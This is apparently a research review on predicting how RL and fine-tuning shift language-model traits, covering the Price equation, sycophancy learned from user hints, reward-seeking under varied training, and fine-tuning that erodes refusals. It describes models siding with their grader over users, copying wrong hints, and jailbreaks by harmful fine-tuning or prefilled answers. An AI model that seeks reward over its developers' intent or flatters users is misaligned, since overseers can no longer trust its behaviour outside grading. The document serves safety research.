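where p(answer) is the probability that the model gives the answer. If all the answers to a question earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the question has no effect on the weights. A phrase that the model uses only on easy questions will appear in many correct answers, but this alone does not make GRPO strengthen it, because the phrase has to accompany reward among answers to the same question.

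### The Price equation for traits

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this process with an equation George Price published in 1970 to explain how the average of a trait changes from one generation of a population to the next. Here the population is the set of the model's possible answers.

Let s be an answer's trait score, for instance 1 if the answer is sycophantic and 0 otherwise. The trait level T is the average of s over the model's answers to a fixed set of test prompts. Let an answer's weight ω be its probability after the update divided by its probability before. The average of ω over the old model's answers is 1 because the new probabilities add up to 1.

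Averaging over the new model's answers is the same as averaging over the old model's answers with the weights ω. If the update also changes an answer's score from s to s + Δs, the new trait level is the average of ω(s + Δs), and the change is

ΔT = average of ωs − average of s + average of ωΔs

Since ω averages 1, the first two terms are the covariance of ω and s, which gives the Price equation:

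ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + average of ωΔs

The covariance, called the selection term, is the change that comes from the model giving different answers. The transmission term, the average of ωΔs, is the change that comes from the same answers getting different scores. This term is zero when sycophancy is judged from the text, because the same answer gets the same score whichever version of the model wrote it. It can be nonzero when the score is based on a trait direction in the activations, because an update can change the activations on the same text.

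Suppose half of a model's answers are sycophantic, and an update gives those answers a weight of 1.2 and the rest a weight of 0.8. The average of ωs is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. Subtracting the old level of 0.5 gives a covariance of 0.1, so the trait level rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

These weights can arise without any reward for sycophancy. Suppose half the answers are correct, and the update gives each correct answer a weight of 1.4 and each wrong one a weight of 0.6. If 75 percent of the sycophantic answers are correct, their average weight is 0.75 × 1.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 1.2. Then only 25 percent of the other answers are correct, so their average weight is 0.8. If both kinds of answer were correct equally often, sycophancy would stay at 0.5.

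The covariance is zero if no answers show the trait, and small if few do, so a rare trait spreads slowly at first. If 1 percent of answers show it and every update multiplies its odds by 1.5, the share of answers showing it rises by half a percentage point after the first update but reaches 37 percent after ten. Multiplying the first change by ten would give a forecast of only 6 percent.

### Tests on small models

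Soubki and colleagues first applied the equation to a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each, which they trained with 2,000 GRPO updates. Each answer had a hidden quality that set its chance of a reward. Some answers also had a trait, which the researchers made more common, less common or equally common among high-quality answers. The trait spread when it accompanied high quality and declined when it accompanied low quality, although the reward was the same in every case.

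The equation reproduced the trait's path exactly when every probability was known, because the average of ωs is then the new trait level by definition. The test with sampled answers is more informative. With at least 64 samples per update, the estimated change over the whole run was within about half a percentage point of the true change.

They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions with four options. Except in a control run, each prompt included a hint from the user, such as "My guess is B". The hint was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Each run lasted 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers per question.

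The sycophancy measurement used 512 test questions, each with two different wrong hints. The score is how often the model chose a particular wrong option when the hint suggested it, minus how often it chose that same option when the hint suggested the other one. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and a model that always copies them scores 1.

Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. Models trained with hints that were right 10 or 25 percent of the time, or with no hints, ended up following almost none. The change computed from the Price equation differed from the measured change by less than 0.033 in every condition, averaged over three seeds.

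Copying the hint was a way to earn the reward, although Soubki and colleagues present sycophancy here as a trait that the reward does not target. A model that can't do the arithmetic earns an average of 0.25 by guessing, and 0.5 by copying hints that are right half the time. When hints are right 25 percent of the time, copying is no better than guessing. A developer could have predicted from the hint accuracies alone which runs would produce sycophancy. The experiment shows a model learning a shortcut, so it is weaker evidence about traits that accompany correct answers without helping to produce them.

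In their last experiment, they trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on GSM8K with 20 GRPO updates and used a sparse autoencoder to track 15 features in one of its middle layers. Before training, they chose the five features whose activity correlated most positively with correct answers, the five that correlated most negatively, and five with almost no correlation. They trained only the layers above the one they measured. This kept each answer's feature scores fixed and made the transmission term zero, but in ordinary training the lower layers would usually change too.

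The Price estimates of the change at each update correlated strongly with the measured changes (r = 0.98, slope 1.02). Features that correlated positively with reward at the start generally became more active, and those that correlated negatively became less active. Neutral features stayed near their starting levels overall, though some changed temporarily.

The study comes closest to a forecast in linking a feature's initial correlation to the direction of its later change, because the researchers measured the correlation before any update. For features with strong correlations, it predicted the direction of the change but not its size. The researchers computed the correlation over answers to many questions at once, so some of it may come from features being active on easy questions, and GRPO does not favor a feature for that reason. A correlation computed among answers to the same question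 might forecast better.

### Why the equation is not yet a forecast

Computing ω requires the probability of each answer after the update, so a developer needs the updated model first. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their method as accounting. A developer who has the updated model could also sample new answers from it and measure the trait directly.

Reweighting the old model's answers gives a much more precise estimate of a trial update's effect than sampling new answers does. Suppose half the answers show a trait, and a developer compares 1,000 answers from the old model with 1,000 from the new one. The sampling error in the difference is about 2.2 percentage points. If the developer instead reweights the 1,000 old answers, and the weights typically differ from 1 by about 0.1, the error is about 0.16 points. A judge needs to rate the old answers only once, and testing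 each candidate update then takes only a forward pass over them. The same procedure works for the ASR when the model samples its answers randomly.

Reweighting the old model's answers fails for behavior that the old model almost never shows. If only one in 10,000 of its answers is harmful, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none, and reweighting that sample can't show that harmful answers have become more common.

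Long answers are also a problem because an answer's weight is a product of one factor per token. If each token's log-probability changes independently with a standard deviation of 0.02, the logarithm of ω for a 10,000-token answer has a standard deviation of 2. A few answers then have most of the total weight, and 1,000 samples are equivalent to only about 18 equally weighted ones. Soubki and colleagues limited answers to 16 tokens in the hint experiment and 256 in the GSM8K experiment, so the close agreement may not hold for models that reason at length.

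### Approximating the weights before the update

A forecaster can replace ω with an approximation from the current weights. If q is the gradient of a test answer's log-probability, then for a small update ω is about 1 + q·d. Putting this into the covariance gives

ΔT ≈ average of (s − T)(q·d)

This is the ordinary first-order forecast, with the trait level as the score. For plain GRPO, the dot product for each test answer is

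q·d = η × average over training answers of A k

where k, a form of the tangent kernel, is the dot product of the log-probability gradients of the test answer and the training answer.

For example, suppose a model copies the user's hint half the time on both a training question and a test question. In training, an answer that copies the hint has an advantage of +1 and one that doesn't has −1. Copying on the test question has a kernel of 2 with copying on the training question and −2 with not copying on the training question. With a learning rate of 0.1, q·d for copying on the test question is 0.1 × (2 + 2)/2 = 0.2. The forecast weights are 1.2 for copying and 0.8 for not copying, so the share of test answers that copy the hint rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If the kernel values had the opposite signs, the same rewards would lower the share to 0.4.

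Even this forecast requires the training answers and their rewards. The forecaster has to sample and grade a batch first, which is often the slowest part of an RL step. Before sampling, the forecaster can predict only the average update over possible batches, and the actual update will differ from it by chance.

A simpler approximation needs no gradients. It assumes that an answer's weight depends only on its own reward r:

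ω ≈ 1 + c(r − average of r), and therefore ΔT ≈ c Cov(r, s)

The constant c depends on the learning rate and has to be fitted to earlier updates. In the first example, where correct answers had a weight of 1.4, c is 0.8 and the covariance of reward and sycophancy is 0.125, so the rise is again 0.1.

The hint experiment shows how badly this approximation can fail. All the hints on the test questions were wrong, so a copied answer would never earn a reward. The covariance of reward and copying on these questions therefore can't be positive, so the approximation predicts that copying will not increase. But models trained on mostly correct hints learned to copy almost every wrong hint. The covariance on the training questions would give the right sign, but only because copying carried over to the test questions. Predicting whether a habit will carry over requires the kernel.

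Forecasting a whole run is harder still, because the covariance changes during the run. If weights depend only on rewards, the change in the covariance depends on a more complicated average, whose change depends on another, and so on without end. Soubki and colleagues note that a forecast needs a closure, an extra assumption that ends this chain.

The rewards-only approximation is one possible closure, in which training changes how many answers are correct but not how often the correct ones are sycophantic. In the example, 75 percent of correct answers were sycophantic, so sycophancy would keep rising as long as accuracy did, from 50 percent to 75 percent once every answer was correct. In the GSM8K experiment, however, the features levelled off after three to five updates while accuracy on the training questions continued to improve.

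A developer who expects an unwanted trait to spread can also change the reward. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty λs, where s is the trait score. Under the rewards-only approximation, the trait stops spreading when λ equals the covariance of reward and trait divided by the variance of the trait. In the example that is 0.125/0.25 = 0.5, so each sycophantic answer would have to lose half a point. They did not test the penalty, and the developer must know which trait to penalize.

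### Varied training and reward-seeking

A reward-seeking model habitually reasons about how to get a high reward and acts on that reasoning. This habit could increase reward in every task, whereas copying a user's hint does so only in tasks that contain useful hints. A reward-seeking model may do well on every training task but behave badly where it expects no grading, or where the grader would reward something the developer did not intend.

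Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, which people have so far mostly discussed qualitatively. The researchers tested it on several RL pipelines. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

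A toy model in *Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how variety could have this effect. The model sorts answers into those that involve reward-seeking and those that don't. If p is the share of reward-seeking answers, the average reward is

R = p × (reward-seeking skill) + (1 − p) × (local skill)

Each skill is the average reward for answers of that kind. Local skill comes from habits that work in one environment and may not help in others.

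If a fraction p of the answers are reward-seeking, the covariance of reward and reward-seeking is p(1 − p) times the gap between the two skills. With a gap of 0.3, the covariance is 0.075 when half the answers are reward-seeking, but only 0.0003 when one in 1,000 is. Reward-seeking therefore spreads slowly at first, even if it works better. While it is rare, nearly all the training answers improve the local skill. If the local skill catches up before reward-seeking has spread, training stops favoring reward-seeking.

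Training on varied environments slows the growth of local skill. If a run makes 1,000 updates in a single environment, all of them can improve the same local skill. If those updates are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local skill gets only ten. But all 1,000 can still strengthen reward-seeking if it carries over fully from one environment to another.

In the toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to win. The relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. Simulations with environments of differing similarity showed the same pattern, as long as reward-seeking had an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the local skills did.

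The toy model's result depends mostly on those two conditions, and whether they hold for language models is an empirical question. One reader of the post pointed out that arithmetic probably also carries over well between environments without being a form of reward-seeking. Varied training might therefore mainly strengthen general skills that developers want. The toy model also assumes that improving a local skill doesn't help the reward-seeking answers, and that every answer is one of the two kinds. The post suggests testing the toy model in small language models where researchers can measure, and perhaps set, the skill gap and the amount of transfer.

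A developer can estimate some of these quantities before an update. They could sample answers, have another model mark those whose reasoning mentions the grader, and compare the rewards of the marked and unmarked answers. If one answer in 10,000 mentions the grader in its reasoning, finding about 100 of them would take a million samples. The amount of transfer between environments again depends on the kernel.

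Motives that lead to the same answers also earn the same reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that would do equally well in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. If an honest model and a reward-seeking one would answer every training question the same way, their answers have the same covariance with reward. A forecast of which motive will spread then has to be based on the model's starting tendencies, and a test has to use prompts on which the two motives lead to different answers.

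Apollo Research and OpenAI built such a test in July 2026. They took checkpoints from different stages of an RL run of OpenAI's o3 model and used synthetic documents to teach each one that its grader and another authority, such as its users, preferred different things. Later checkpoints sided with the grader more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a LessWrong post, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. RL can therefore increase reward-seeking in one model without doing so in another. Following one model through RL can't show whether the variety of its training makes the difference. Testing that would require comparing narrow and varied training from the same starting weights.

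### Extrapolating from the early part of a run

Another way to forecast an RL run is to train for a while and extrapolate the weights. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that this works well for reasoning performance. For each weight matrix, they took the total change ΔW from RL and kept only the largest rank-one component of its singular value decomposition. They scaled this component up to the norm of the full change and added it to the original weights. On average, the resulting models reached 99 percent of the fully trained models' reasoning performance.

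This strongest piece also changed in a nearly linear way during training. Cai and colleagues report an average R² of 0.914, where 1 is a perfect linear fit. They predicted the piece's later state from early checkpoints with an average error below 5 percent. Their method, AlphaRL, uses such predictions to skip the rest of the run, which made training up to 2.5 times faster and kept more than 96 percent of the final performance.

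The prediction error is better evidence than the R². The R² comes from fitting each checkpoint's accuracy as a linear function of the direction of the strongest piece. That direction is a vector with thousands of entries, far more than the number of checkpoints in a run, so a linear fit can look good even when the relationship is not linear. The percentages of retained performance also overstate how much of the improvement from training is retained, because they compare total accuracy. If RL raised accuracy from 60 to 80 percent, a model with 96 percent of the final accuracy would have 84 percent of the improvement.

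Cai and colleagues measured reasoning, not safety, so the strongest piece could contain nearly all of the improvement in maths while the change in refusals lies in the pieces they discarded. A nearly linear path through weight space also doesn't imply a linear change in behavior. When they added the strongest piece at increasing strengths, reasoning performance rose quickly and then levelled off, peaking at about 0.7 times the full length. Refusals could change just as unevenly, as they did when Qwen3-8B's safety collapsed late in its drift.

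A developer could test whether the method works for safety by training for the first part of an RL run, extrapolating all the weights to the end of the run, and measuring refusals in the extrapolated model. Comparing those refusals with the finished model's would show how much of the safety change the extrapolation missed. Extrapolation is less promising for supervised fine-tuning. Cai and colleagues did not find one dominant piece or a near-linear path there, and the weight changes were 10 to 100 times larger than in RL.

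## Where the approximations break down in large networks

Local approximations lose accuracy over the larger distances that supervised fine-tuning usually covers. How quickly they do so depends on the curvature.

### When the step is too large

Take one direction in weight space, along which the training loss has slope g and curvature h. An SGD step with learning rate η changes the loss by

−ηg² + ½η²hg² = −ηg²(1 − ηh/2)

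The first-order forecast of the change in loss from one gradient step is −ηg², where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature h of 2, the loss falls by 10 percent less than forecast. At a curvature of 20 it doesn't fall at all, and at higher curvatures it rises. This limit, 2/η, also determines whether training is stable, because each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. At a curvature of 21 the factor is −1.1, so each step moves the weights past the minimum and leaves them 10 percent further from it than before.

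In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and co-authors found that when neural networks are trained by gradient descent on the full training set, the largest curvature tends to rise until it is close to this limit, 2/η, and then stay around there. The loss goes up and down from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods. They called this regime the edge of stability.

A second-order expansion can't describe the edge of stability, because with a constant curvature above 2/η the swings would grow forever. As the weights swing across a steep valley, the third-order term adds a push to the average gradient towards wider parts of the valley, which lowers the curvature and stops the growth. Later work on "central flows", also led by Cohen, includes this push in an equation for the average path, which can predict where training goes without following every swing.

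Adam divides each weight's step by √v, so the relevant curvature is the one after the same rescaling. Its running average of gradients dampens oscillations, which raises the stability limit on this curvature from 2/η to 38/η at the usual β₁ of 0.9. Because v adapts during training, the weights can also enter regions where the unscaled curvature is very high.

These results describe the training loss, mostly in long runs. In a short fine-tuning run with a low learning rate, the curvature may never reach the limit, and training with small batches tends to keep it below the limit. The safety score has its own Hessian, so a step that is small enough to forecast the training loss accurately can still be too large to forecast the safety score.

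*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* reports measurements of the first- and second-order terms at each training step in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The researchers fine-tuned the model on narrow data mixed with different amounts of pretraining data, then trained it on pretraining data alone, which undid the fine-tuning. The second-order (curvature) term contributed more to this reversal when the fine-tuning data was more concentrated. The loss curved most sharply along the direction of the updates that undid the fine-tuning. Further training could therefore erase the fine-tuned behavior even when the fine-tuning and pretraining gradients did not conflict, and a first-order forecast would have missed the damage. Safety training is often narrow too, but the experiment measured loss on the fine-tuning data, not refusals.

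### Tests of linearized fine-tuning

A linearized model approximates each output as its value at the starting weights plus the dot product of its gradient there and the change in the weights. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources*, compared linearized and real outputs for twelve language models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned mainly with LoRA and report similar results for full fine-tuning. For Llama-3-8B, the relative error was 0.00003 when the weights had moved by 0.05 percent of their total length, and 0.0005 when they had moved by 0.25 percent. For the other eleven models, the error at 0.25 percent was between 0.004 and 0.007.

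These errors are less reassuring than they look, because they are squared and relative to the whole output. An error of 0.005 means the linearized output is off by about 7 percent. If a refusal margin falls from 7 logits to 6.5, a 7 percent error is nearly half a logit, almost as large as the change. The team also started from a model it had already trained on all the tasks and then fine-tuned it on some of them, whereas a forecaster has to start from a model that has not seen the new data.

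Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets*, started from the original model instead. They tested LoRA and adapters, which are small trainable layers inserted into a frozen model. The table shows the errors they reported.

| Model | LoRA, 0.05% distance | LoRA, 0.25% distance | Adapters, 0.25% distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.0009 | 0.0054 | 0.070 |
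| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0007 | 0.0052 | 0.075 |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.007 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00003 | 0.0005 | 0.000003 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.0025 | 0.023 | 0.000002 |

Larger models were not consistently more linear. The 13-billion-parameter model had the largest errors with LoRA and the smallest with adapters. The LoRA figures for the 8-billion-parameter Llama are identical to those in the 2024 paper, including the error bars, even though the starting weights and tasks differ, so the two sets are best treated as a single measurement. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), by contrast, the gap in accuracy between real and linearized fine-tuning shrank as models grew. Those experiments used CLIP models, which match images with text.

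The 2025 paper also forecasts the results of whole fine-tuning runs. The researchers computed gradients once at the original weights, used them to find the weights that best fit a given combination of datasets in the linearized model, and estimated the resulting performance. This took about 105 times less compute than fine-tuning, and the estimated losses were within 5 percent of the true ones. Yet across 50 random combinations of three datasets, the correlation between estimated and true performance was at most 0.6. If the combinations all lead to similar losses, a forecast can be close to each loss and still rank the combinations poorly. Safety forecasts have the same problem, because the change in a safety score is often small compared with the score itself.

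Comparing gradients directly worked even less well. In Li and colleagues' 2024 paper, the similarity of two tasks' average gradients correlated at below 0.2 with the loss after training on both.

Afzal and colleagues tested how much their penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights improves the approximation. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and compared its predictions with those of a linearized model. Without the penalty, the weights moved a distance of 2.5, and the KL divergence between the predictions was 0.54. The strongest penalty reduced the distance to 0.29 but the divergence only to 0.32, and accuracy fell from 91.6 to 89.3 percent. If 0.32 is an average per example, it is equivalent to the fine-tuned model giving an answer a probability of 95 percent when the linearized model gives it 61 percent. Their theoretical upper bound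 on the gap between the two models also keeps growing with training time, even with the penalty.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), an overview of theory, suggests that language models are nearly linear during fine-tuning, citing Malladi and colleagues and Ren and Sutherland. But as described earlier, the linearity those two papers support is looser than a safety forecast needs.

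Linearity in the weights also doesn't mean that the effects of different training data add up. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026) predicted how models would perform after training on different subsets of tasks in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*. For small models learning modular arithmetic, a method that allowed tasks to interact had about a third of the error of one that added their effects. Forecasts that sum a score for each training example miss such interactions.

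### The abrupt switch from refusing to complying

Even when a forecast of the refusal margin is exact, the attack success rate can seem to change without warning. Suppose the margins of many harmful requests follow a bell curve with a mean of 6 logits and a standard deviation of 1.5. Each update lowers every margin by 0.5 logits, and the model complies with a request when its margin is negative.

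| Updates | Average margin | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 9 |
| 10 | 1 | 25 |
| 12 | 0 | 50 |
| 16 | −2 | 91 |

The first six updates use up half of the average margin but raise the ASR to only 2 percent. The next six raise it to 50 percent. A developer who extrapolates the ASR from the first six updates would predict about 5 percent, while one who extrapolates the margins would correctly predict 50 percent.

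Real data can show the same pattern. When Qi and colleagues trained the Llama-2 chat model on harmful examples, the ASR rose by 21 points in the first two updates and by 54 in the next two. If the margins follow a bell curve of constant width, the average margin fell by nearly the same amount both times, from 2.2 standard deviations to 0.8 and then to −0.7.

The switch from refusing to complying happens mostly in the first few tokens of an answer. Qi and colleagues compared aligned models with their unaligned versions on harmful answers and found that the two versions' predictions differed much more for the first few tokens than for later ones. When they started a harmful answer for the aligned models, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50 percent as they supplied more tokens. During training on harmful examples, the loss and the gradients were also largest at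 the first few tokens, so the updates acted most strongly where refusals are weakest.

Guo and colleagues found signs of the same switch after training on harmless data. They applied the model's output layer to the activations at earlier layers to measure how strongly each layer points toward refusing or complying. In an aligned Llama, refusal tokens had higher logits than compliance tokens in the final layers. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal logits still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance logits rose earlier and further. Starting the answer with "I'm sorry" reduced the attack success rate from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in one fine-tuned Llama and from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in another.

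They also copied activations from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the final layer's activations at the first answer position restored 96.9 percent of the refusal margin. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only the output layer comes after those activations, so the copy was bound to restore almost the whole margin. Copies at earlier layers restored less, which is more informative because it implies that fine-tuning also changed the later layers.

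To forecast ASR, a developer should therefore forecast each request's margin and count how many will fall below zero. This takes a separate gradient for each request. A version that uses less compute measures every current margin, forecasts only the average shift and adds it to each one, but it fails if the update affects some requests much more than others.

### How 25 updates change the safety geometry

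Even a correct forecast of the first update becomes outdated if the gradients and curvatures change during training. Guo and colleagues measured how much they change. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both as released and after extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples, which reduced the ASR to zero in every case. They then trained all the models on Alpaca in three ways: updating all the weights, using LoRA, or using adaptive sharpness-aware minimization (ASAM). ASAM computes the gradient at weights shifted slightly to increase the loss and applies it to the original weights, which steers training towards flatter regions. The table gives the ASR in percent after 100 and after 5,000 training examples.

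| Starting model | All weights | ASAM | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 75.4, 71.2 | 63.3, 68.5 | 2.4, 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 85.7, 74.8 | 77.6, 67.3 | 24.5, 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 59.6, 67.6 | 42.1, 49.4 | 11.0, 31.2 |
| Qwen, as released | 63.6, 57.9 | 32.7, 60.3 | 4.5, 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 72.4, 69.4 | 18.7, 52.1 | 0.1, 21.2 |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 67.5, 57.6 | 24.5, 34.2 | 2.5, 16.7 |

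The Llama trained on 256 extra safety examples started with an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, but after fine-tuning on the same 100 Alpaca examples, it was less safe than the released version. A model's initial ASR therefore poorly predicts how easily fine-tuning will make it unsafe. Early results with LoRA also poorly predict later ones, as happened with the released Llama.

The three methods used different learning rates and batch sizes, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the method. The settings for training all the weights were also harsh. After 5,000 examples, the released Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had fallen from 68.6 to 28.0 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. With LoRA, the score was still 65.3 percent.

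Guo and colleagues argue that training can damage safety even when its gradients don't conflict with the safety gradient. The Alpaca examples that He's method ranks lowest still raised one aligned Llama's ASR to 54 percent, compared with 83 percent for random examples. The other two versions of Llama also had ASRs between 52 and 55 percent after training on the lowest-ranked examples.

However, even the lowest-ranked examples may have some conflict. If all the Alpaca examples push the model away from refusing, the bottom 100 do too, and a first-order forecast could predict the damage correctly. To rule this out, the researchers would have to show that the forecast for those 100 examples was zero or positive. The 29-point gap between these examples and random ones also suggests that conflict explains a good part of the damage.

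Their alternative explanation is a change in curvature. They computed the empirical Fisher matrix on refusals before and after 25 updates on the 100 Alpaca examples. The largest eigenvalue fell in the middle layers but rose by a factor of 11.2 in one weight matrix of the last layer. When computed on science questions, the same matrix's largest eigenvalue rose by a factor of only 1.2, and accuracy on those questions fell less than refusals did. A quadratic forecast using the original refusal eigenvalue would be about 11 times too low for a further step along the sharpest direction in that last-layer matrix.

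The loss of refusals may have caused the increase in curvature, rather than the reverse. A model that now assigns low probability to refusing has larger gradients on written refusals, and gradients only 3.3 times as long would raise the eigenvalue 11-fold. Researchers could test this by measuring the curvature and the refusal margin after each of the 25 updates to see which changes first. They should also compute the Fisher matrix on answers sampled from the model, which avoids the problem with fixed refusals. Springer and colleagues also suspect that changed geometry explains why their Overlap Score failed under LoRA.

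### A landscape that seems to stay the same

Bach and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that fine-tuning leaves the loss landscape for harmful content largely intact. They measured the loss of six models on 330 harmful examples before and after fine-tuning. The correlation between the two was at least 0.99 for four of the models and about 0.8 for the other two. On ordinary instructions from Dolly and Alpaca, it was between −0.06 and 0.55.

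They also shifted the weights of Llama-3-8B along two directions and measured the loss at each point of a 20-by-20 grid. Fine-tuning changed the pattern of curvature across the grid by 1.46 percent for harmful content and 20.37 percent for general instructions, measured as one minus the correlation between the patterns before and after.

Both findings can be true because they concern different properties. Bach and colleagues measured a correlation, which ignores scale, so it would show no difference even if fine-tuning had multiplied the curvature everywhere by 11.2. Guo and colleagues measured that scale. They also used written refusals, while Bach and colleagues used harmful content from a benchmark of requests. The loss on those requests may partly reflect how predictable their wording is, which fine-tuning could leave unchanged while it destroys refusals.

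The grid also can't show whether the sensitive directions rotated. Bach and colleagues computed the two directions separately for each model, so a similar pattern could appear along different directions. Their results are therefore weak evidence that a safety gradient or Fisher matrix from the starting weights will still work later. A direct test would use the same directions in both models and compare the size of the curvature as well as its pattern.

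Bach and colleagues' repair method shows that local approximations can still be useful when computed at the current weights. The method takes the gradient that raises the loss on harmful content, multiplies it by an approximate inverse Hessian based mostly on data on which the model's performance should not change, and moves the fine-tuned weights a short distance in the resulting direction. After the repair, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 3.0 percent of the requests in one benchmark and Qwen2.5-7B to 1.5 percent, both lower than with the other methods they tested.

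### A direction that emerges in the first 20 updates

Changes in geometry would matter less if they were predictable. In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, Poppi and Lukas propose that large early phases of training create a dominant pattern of behavior and that later safety training moves the model only slightly away from it, so fine-tuning should tend to move the model back toward that pattern. They defined a reversion direction from the model's training history and measured how closely the change in its activations followed it.

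The cosine between the movement and the reversion direction was 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 after both 20 and 100. The reversion direction therefore accounted for about 18 percent of the movement's squared length at first and 42 percent later. A forecast based only on the first update would underestimate this share. Springer and colleagues' theory includes a related effect, in which a path that starts in a harmless direction bends towards a sensitive one.

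Every measured cosine was higher than 99 percent of those for random directions. This is weak evidence that the direction matters, because activations tend to vary much more along a few directions than along others. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers blocked movement along the direction during training. The rate of harmful answers was 8.5 percent, compared with 19 percent without blocking, and the model lost little performance on the task. The remaining 8.5 percent must have other causes or predate the fine-tuning.

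Before fine-tuning starts, a forecaster can obtain a direction defined by the model's past training. But the cosine measures only which way the activations move, not how far they move or how many refusals will disappear as a result. Finding the direction also requires knowledge of the model's earlier training, which users of a released model may not have.

Other experiments suggest that models quickly return to earlier behavior. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers trained models towards a target such as safety for different numbers of steps, then trained them on reversed or unrelated data. Performance quickly returned to its original level, regardless of how long the first phase lasted.

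Activations also change most at the start of fine-tuning. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) describes the shape of a model's activations on harmful prompts by features such as clusters and loops. Most of the change in shape came early, and in 11 of 12 combinations of model and training objective it was more concentrated there than chance would predict. The change peaked later in models with about a billion parameters than in Phi-3 and Mistral-7B. Measurements from before training may therefore become outdated fastest during the first updates, the ones a forecaster most wants to predict.

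### Learning rate, batch size and weight averaging

Kim and colleagues show that the training recipe alone can change how much fine-tuning damages safety. They varied the learning rate, the batch size and gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients of several batches before each update. When gentler settings slowed learning, they trained for more epochs so that the models still learned the task. Larger batches, more accumulation and lower learning rates all reduced the attack success rate at similar task performance.

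If the gradients stayed constant, halving the learning rate and doubling the number of updates would leave a first-order forecast unchanged. The lower attack success rate with gentler settings suggests that large or noisy steps do damage that a first-order forecast doesn't account for. Kim and colleagues matched the runs by performance rather than by the product of learning rate and number of updates, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

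They also compared several methods of protecting the Llama-2 chat model during training. The table gives its ASR in percent and its score from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a test of instruction following.

| Method | Dolly: ASR | Dolly: MT-Bench | Alpaca: ASR | Alpaca: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.0 | 4.46 | 18.5 | 4.98 |
| Best settings | 4.6 | 4.89 | 8.1 | 4.67 |
| Penalty on distance moved | 14.4 | 3.81 | 18.5 | 4.13 |
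| Mixed-in safety examples | 4.8 | 4.30 | 9.8 | 4.97 |
| A-GEM | 0.6 | 3.81 | 2.3 | 4.16 |
| Weight averaging | 2.7 | 4.33 | 3.1 | 5.38 |

Weight averaging keeps a running average of the model's weights, and Kim and colleagues recommend it because it needs no safety data. They give the rule as

average ← η × average + (1 − η) × current weights

where η is now the averaging weight, not the learning rate. The rule as written doesn't explain so large an effect. With their preferred η of 0.25, the average trails the current weights by only a third of an update, so it would be almost the same model. The actual procedure may differ from the formula, and a forecaster would need to know how before predicting its effect.

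Penalizing the distance that weights moved barely helped, although Kim and colleagues also found that models whose weights had moved further tended to have a higher attack success rate. A large distance is therefore a warning sign, but limiting it doesn't ensure safety.

In another test, they added random noise to the weights. Refusals disappeared at a standard deviation of 0.004, while general performance declined slowly. This may not contradict Springer and colleagues' calculation that random updates should be harmless, because the noise was far larger than a typical fine-tuning update. If a typical weight has a size of about 0.02, the noise changed the weight vector by 20 percent of its length. In Li and colleagues' 2024 experiments, full fine-tuning changed it by about 0.25 percent.

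### What re-measuring can repair

The most direct remedy for outdated measurements is to repeat them during training. A-GEM, a method from research on continual learning, does this at every step. It computes the gradient r of the loss on some safety examples and compares it with the training gradient g. If g·r is negative, an SGD step would raise the safety loss, so A-GEM removes the conflicting part:

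g ← g − (g·r / r·r) r

After A-GEM corrects the gradient, the first-order forecast of the change in safety loss is exactly zero. In Kim and colleagues' experiments with Dolly, A-GEM reduced the attack success rate from 16.0 to 0.6 percent, which suggests that up-to-date first-order forecasts capture most of the damage. However, Adam rescales the corrected gradient and can reintroduce some of the conflict, and the correction does not remove the curvature term.

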